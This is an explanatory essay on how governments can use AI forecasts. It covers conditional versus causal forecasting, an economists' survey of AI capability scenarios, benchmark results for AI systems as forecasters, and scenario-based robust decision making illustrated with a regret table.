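A government deciding how to prepare for AI needs to know what would happen under each of its options. It can't learn this from a single probability that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, because that number combines a judgement about technology with a guess about what governments and companies will decide.

### Splitting a forecast in two

Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone has a probability of 0.7 if nobody deliberately slows AI development and 0.2 if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is s, the overall forecast is

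0.7 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s = 0.7 − 0.5s

| Chance of a slowdown | Forecast without a slowdown | Forecast with a slowdown | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

Two people who give an AI milestone probabilities of 0.65 and 0.40 may agree completely about the technology and disagree only about how likely a political decision to slow development is. Even if both publish 0.5, they may disagree about both the technology and the politics. One might give the milestone a probability of 0.7 without a slowdown but see a 40% chance of a slowdown, while the other rules out a slowdown and doubts the technology. They can find where they disagree by stating the probability of a slowdown separately from the probability of the milestone with and without one. The AI Futures Project publishes only the forecast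 without a slowdown, since it assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

However, most conditional forecasts can never be scored, because their conditions never occur. If a slowdown happens, nobody will learn whether 0.7 was a good forecast for a world without a slowdown. Ten yes-or-no decisions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and only one will happen.

The two conditional forecasts also stay the same only if whatever changes the chance of a slowdown has no bearing on the technology. That might be true of an election result, but probably not of an accident.

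### Why a conditional forecast isn't a causal one

Governments might slow AI development after a serious accident, and the same accident might reveal that AI systems are much less reliable than people thought. Suppose an accident is as likely as not, and the other probabilities are as follows:

| | Chance of a slowdown | Milestone without a slowdown | Milestone with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
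| No serious accident | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Serious accident | 80% | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Out of 100 equally likely futures, 50 have a slowdown, and 40 of those slowdowns follow an accident. The milestone arrives in 0.1 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 of these 50 futures, so its probability given a slowdown is 0.2. It arrives in 0.8 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 35 of the 50 futures without a slowdown, so its probability without one is 0.7.

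These conditional forecasts are the same as before, and they differ by 0.5. But the slowdown itself lowers the probability by only 0.2, whether or not there has been an accident. The other 0.3 is because accidents are much more common in the futures with a slowdown. A minister who attributed the whole difference to the policy would overestimate its effect by a factor of 2.5.

The old conditional forecasts would also mislead people after an accident. The chance of a slowdown would then be 80%, so the formula would give 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.30, but the correct forecast is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14.

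Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example from politics. A forecaster might expect a weak economy in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election, but only because a weak economy in 2026 would help them win. After talking to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander describes correcting for this by adding variables such as the state of the economy before the vote. If the forecast still changes when only the winner changes, the difference is closer to a causal effect. In the accident example, a minister would add the accident as a variable and compare 0.8 with 0.6, or 0.3 with 0.1. Forecasting all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no variables would be tedious for people, but an AI system can do it easily.

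Adding variables works only if the forecaster knows which ones matter. A government might slow development because of secret evidence that AI is about to become dangerous, and an outsider can't include that evidence. Adding some variables also makes the estimate worse. If a slowdown works by reducing the number of chips companies buy, a forecaster who holds chip purchases fixed will wrongly conclude that the slowdown has almost no effect. And no government has yet imposed a broad slowdown on AI, with or without an accident, so the probabilities in the table would have to come from a model or from judgement.

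Forecasting companies have begun to offer the two kinds of forecast separately. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends one tool for events outside the customer's control and another for the customer's own decisions. The second tool forecasts what each option would cause.

### What economists expect under each scenario

Researchers can use conditional questions to find out why experts disagree. The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* described three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario and forecast the American economy in each.

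| Scenario | Economists' average probability | Economists' median forecast of annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Weighting the three growth rates by these probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as economists' median forecast when they weren't asked to assume a scenario. If an economist raised the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50% and reduced the other two in proportion, the weighted average would rise only to 2.8%. The increase is small because the typical economist expects even the rapid scenario to add little to growth by 2030.

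The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts and divided the total variance for 2030 growth into four parts. Individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounted for 78.7% of the variance, and their uncertainty about which scenario would occur accounted for 4.9%. Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounted for 0.3%. The standard deviations for these two kinds of disagreement are about 0.6 and 0.08 percentage points of growth.

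The method somewhat understates disagreement about capability, because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagreed most about the slow scenario, and the middle half gave it a probability between 17% and 60%. But growth in the slow and moderate scenarios differs by only 0.6 percentage points, so raising the slow scenario's probability from 17% to 60% changes an economist's forecast by about a quarter of a point. Within either scenario, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts spans 0.7 to 0.8 points, so disagreement about effects still appears to be larger.

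The scenarios also combine software with robotics, so two economists may have imagined different machines when they forecast growth in the rapid scenario. The method would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. The researchers think the problem was small, because respondents interpreted the scenarios in broadly similar ways in their written explanations.

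The results may not represent economists and AI experts in general. About 3% of invited experts completed the survey, although weighting the economists' answers to match the people invited made little difference. The survey's website also displayed historical data prominently, which may have encouraged forecasts close to past growth. For 2045–2049, the median economist expected 3.5% annual growth in the rapid scenario, compared with 5.3% for the median AI expert.

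Differences between the scenarios do not isolate the effect of AI. Economists expected 55.0% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 in the rapid scenario and 59.2% in the slow one. That gap equals about 11 million people today, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress probably differ in other ways. A long war, for example, might slow AI development and also change how many people work.

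The researchers asked respondents to estimate the causal effect of each of six policies, ignoring the political conditions that might lead to its adoption. The median economist thought that a programme to retrain displaced workers would raise the share of adults in the labour force in 2030 by half a percentage point, or by a full point in the rapid scenario. Separately, economists gave the programme only a 10% chance of adoption by the end of 2026.

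### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer far more conditional questions than a panel of experts, and on ordinary questions they now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports this result on the institute's own benchmark. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives ForecastBench scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and an average of 62.8 for ordinary people. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always said 50% would score 50.

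However, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are now answering different ones. The institute adjusts for differences in the questions' difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a single old set of human forecasts. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the question.

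Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Professional forecasters beat the AI systems in all four, and the margin was statistically significant in three. Wilson found that by the summer of 2026, the professionals' advantage was too small to be statistically significant.

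AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote, in November 2026. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions.

### Replaying a world

The institute planned to measure causal forecasting with Freeciv, a free strategy game based on the Civilization series, in which several civilisations expand, trade and fight. Researchers can replay a saved game a thousand times to see how often each outcome occurs. They can also change one thing in the saved game and measure the effect.

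Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) have since published results for 24 AI models in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They paused eight Freeciv games at turn 60 and played each one forward 1,000 times. Each model read a report on a game and forecast the probability of an event. It was then given one fact about what happened later and forecast the probability again. The correct second forecast was the share of replays matching that fact in which the event occurred.

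When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models adjusted in the right direction about nine times in ten. But they often adjusted by the wrong amount, and on average the second forecasts were no better than the first. Their typical error was about 34 points, compared with about 25 for a simple baseline that ignored the fact and used how often similar events happened in other games. No model beat that baseline.

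This doesn't show that conditional questions were the main difficulty, because no model beat the corresponding baseline on ordinary Freeciv questions of middling probability either. The baseline also had an advantage because it used other games that the models hadn't seen. Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may understate the models' ability.

The researchers in this study revealed facts without changing anything in the game, so their conditional questions were not causal. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead edited saved Freeciv games, for example by giving a civilisation more money or changing its attitude towards a rival, and compared what followed with what happened in an unedited copy. They also made placebo edits, which should have had little or no effect. Eleven models forecast quantities such as a civilisation's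 wealth with and without each edit.

Most of the models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but nearly all predicted its size poorly. The score for size is 1 minus the ratio of the total error to the total true effect, so predicting no effect scores 0. If an edit raises a quantity by 10 and a model predicts a rise of 25, the error is 15 and the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. In the standard version of the test, all eleven models scored below zero, from −0.65 to −0.08.

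The main problem was overreaction. Models changed their forecasts about as much after placebo edits as after real ones. When Li and colleagues gave one of the models tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, it scored 0.13, which suggests that much of the problem was not knowing how the game works. A minister who asked these models about a policy would have learned something about whether it would help, but would have done better to assume it had no effect than to rely on their estimates of how much it would help.

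Results were better in an epidemic simulator, where Lee and colleagues asked how many people would catch a disease if some of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But epidemics follow well-known equations, and nobody has an equally reliable model of how companies respond to AI regulation.

AI systems can also forecast the effects of some real policies. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the published plans of economic studies, most of them randomised trials, and compared the models' forecasts with results released after their training data ended. Randomisation solves the problem in the accident example because chance decides who receives the treatment, so receiving it carries no information about anything else.

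The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the average effect from the other papers in the sample was used as the forecast. The forecasts were also much more accurate than assuming no effect, unlike those in the Freeciv test. This may be because the models' training data included reports of many similar trials, whereas few people have published the effects of editing a Freeciv game.

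A national slowdown in AI development resembles the game more than the trials, because there are no similar cases to learn from and a government can't randomly assign half of the world's AI companies to it. Forecasts of AI systems' effect on outcomes such as students' test scores are therefore likely to be much better than forecasts of the effects of a limit on computing power.

AI forecasters also seem to share people's tendency to underestimate AI. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it seems to have solved one in September. Lee and colleagues found a similar error on other subjects. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile about a quarter of the time. Quantities 150 turns ahead in Freeciv, most of which grow strongly, exceeded it 56% of the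 time, and historical measles cases in American states 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82% of the time.

### Tool World and Agent World

When nobody can forecast a decision or estimate its effects precisely, planners can still use scenario analysis. They describe a few possible futures in enough detail to compare them, often without estimating how likely each one is.

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) compares two extreme scenarios and stresses that neither is a prediction. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job, including research, without supervision, and companies can run as many copies as their chips allow.

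A growth model simulates both worlds from 2025 to 2045 with varied values for the uncertain inputs. The economy grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World, with a median difference of 2.6 points. By 2045 it is on average about 3.6 times as large as in Tool World. That average depends heavily on a few extreme simulations, since growing faster by the median difference for 20 years would make the economy only about 1.7 times as large.

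Most of this difference follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. Growth in Tool World is limited by the number of people available to do research. Agent World removes that limit and assumes that developers have made its AI systems safe. The study therefore can't show which path is better, but it estimates how much a country might give up by restricting AI to tools. According to Sytsma, the benefits the model leaves out, such as greater safety and stability, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to justify the restriction. Someone who thinks Agent World carries a substantial risk of catastrophe could easily value safety above that.

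Scenario planning can also be useful in itself. Harford points out that it brings experts and decision-makers together to think through possibilities in a structured way, which they miss if they only ask an AI system for a number.

### Plans that work in many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a more systematic use of scenarios in their 2003 RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Their approach, robust decision making, starts with possible plans instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan in many futures, often thousands, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the plan and test it again. They aim for a plan that does tolerably well across many futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

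Suppose a government can either keep its current AI rules or invest now in the staff, monitoring and legal powers it would need to intervene quickly. The table gives each policy a score from 0 to 100 in each of three futures. A policy's regret is how far its score falls below the better policy's score in the same future.

| AI progress | Keep current rules | Prepare to intervene | Regret from keeping the rules | Regret from preparing |
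|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 90 | 75 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 70 | 65 | 0 | 5 |
| Rapid | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

Keeping the current rules is better in two of the three futures but does very badly in the third. Preparing to intervene is never more than 15 points worse than the alternative, so a government that wants to limit its largest regret would prepare.

With the economists' average probabilities for the three scenarios, keeping the current rules has an expected score of 69.3 and preparing has 66.8. Someone who trusts those probabilities and cares only about the average result would therefore keep the current rules, even though that isn't the robust choice.

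### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Critics object that planners can't rank risks using scenarios without probabilities. A government with a limited budget can't prepare for everything, and a vivid scenario may attract more money than a likely one. The choice can also depend on which scenarios someone thought to include. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth future in which officials abuse their new powers, where keeping the rules scores 80 and preparing scores 10. The largest regret from preparing is now 70, compared with 40 from keeping the rules, so the recommendation switches to keeping the rules. This happens even if the abuse is extremely unlikely, because the method as described doesn't weight futures by likelihood.

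Sarma and colleagues reply that military planners routinely prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle without preparation. This reply only partly answers the objection, because deciding that a scenario is plausible is already a rough judgement of its probability.

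A better reply is that planners can bring in probabilities at the end, when they know what they need them for. In the original three futures, if the slow and moderate scenarios keep their relative probabilities, preparing has the higher expected score whenever the rapid scenario's probability is above about 19%. The government therefore only needs to judge whether the probability is above that threshold. The judgement is close in this example, because economists in the survey gave the rapid scenario 14% on average, but a quarter of them gave it 20% or more. The decision depends just as much on the scores in the table, each of which is a causal forecast of what a policy would do in a given future.

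A government can also postpone part of the decision. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing observable triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing without help software projects that last several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. This reduces the need to forecast, as long as the government can act soon enough after a trigger occurs.

If a legislature needs two years to pass a law and time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, horizons would grow about 48-fold in that time, from two weeks of work (80 hours) to nearly two working years. The trigger would have to come much earlier, or the legislature would have to pass the law in advance, to take effect when AI reached the trigger. Officials would also need a reliable way to tell when that had happened, which METR's current tasks can't provide for horizons that long.
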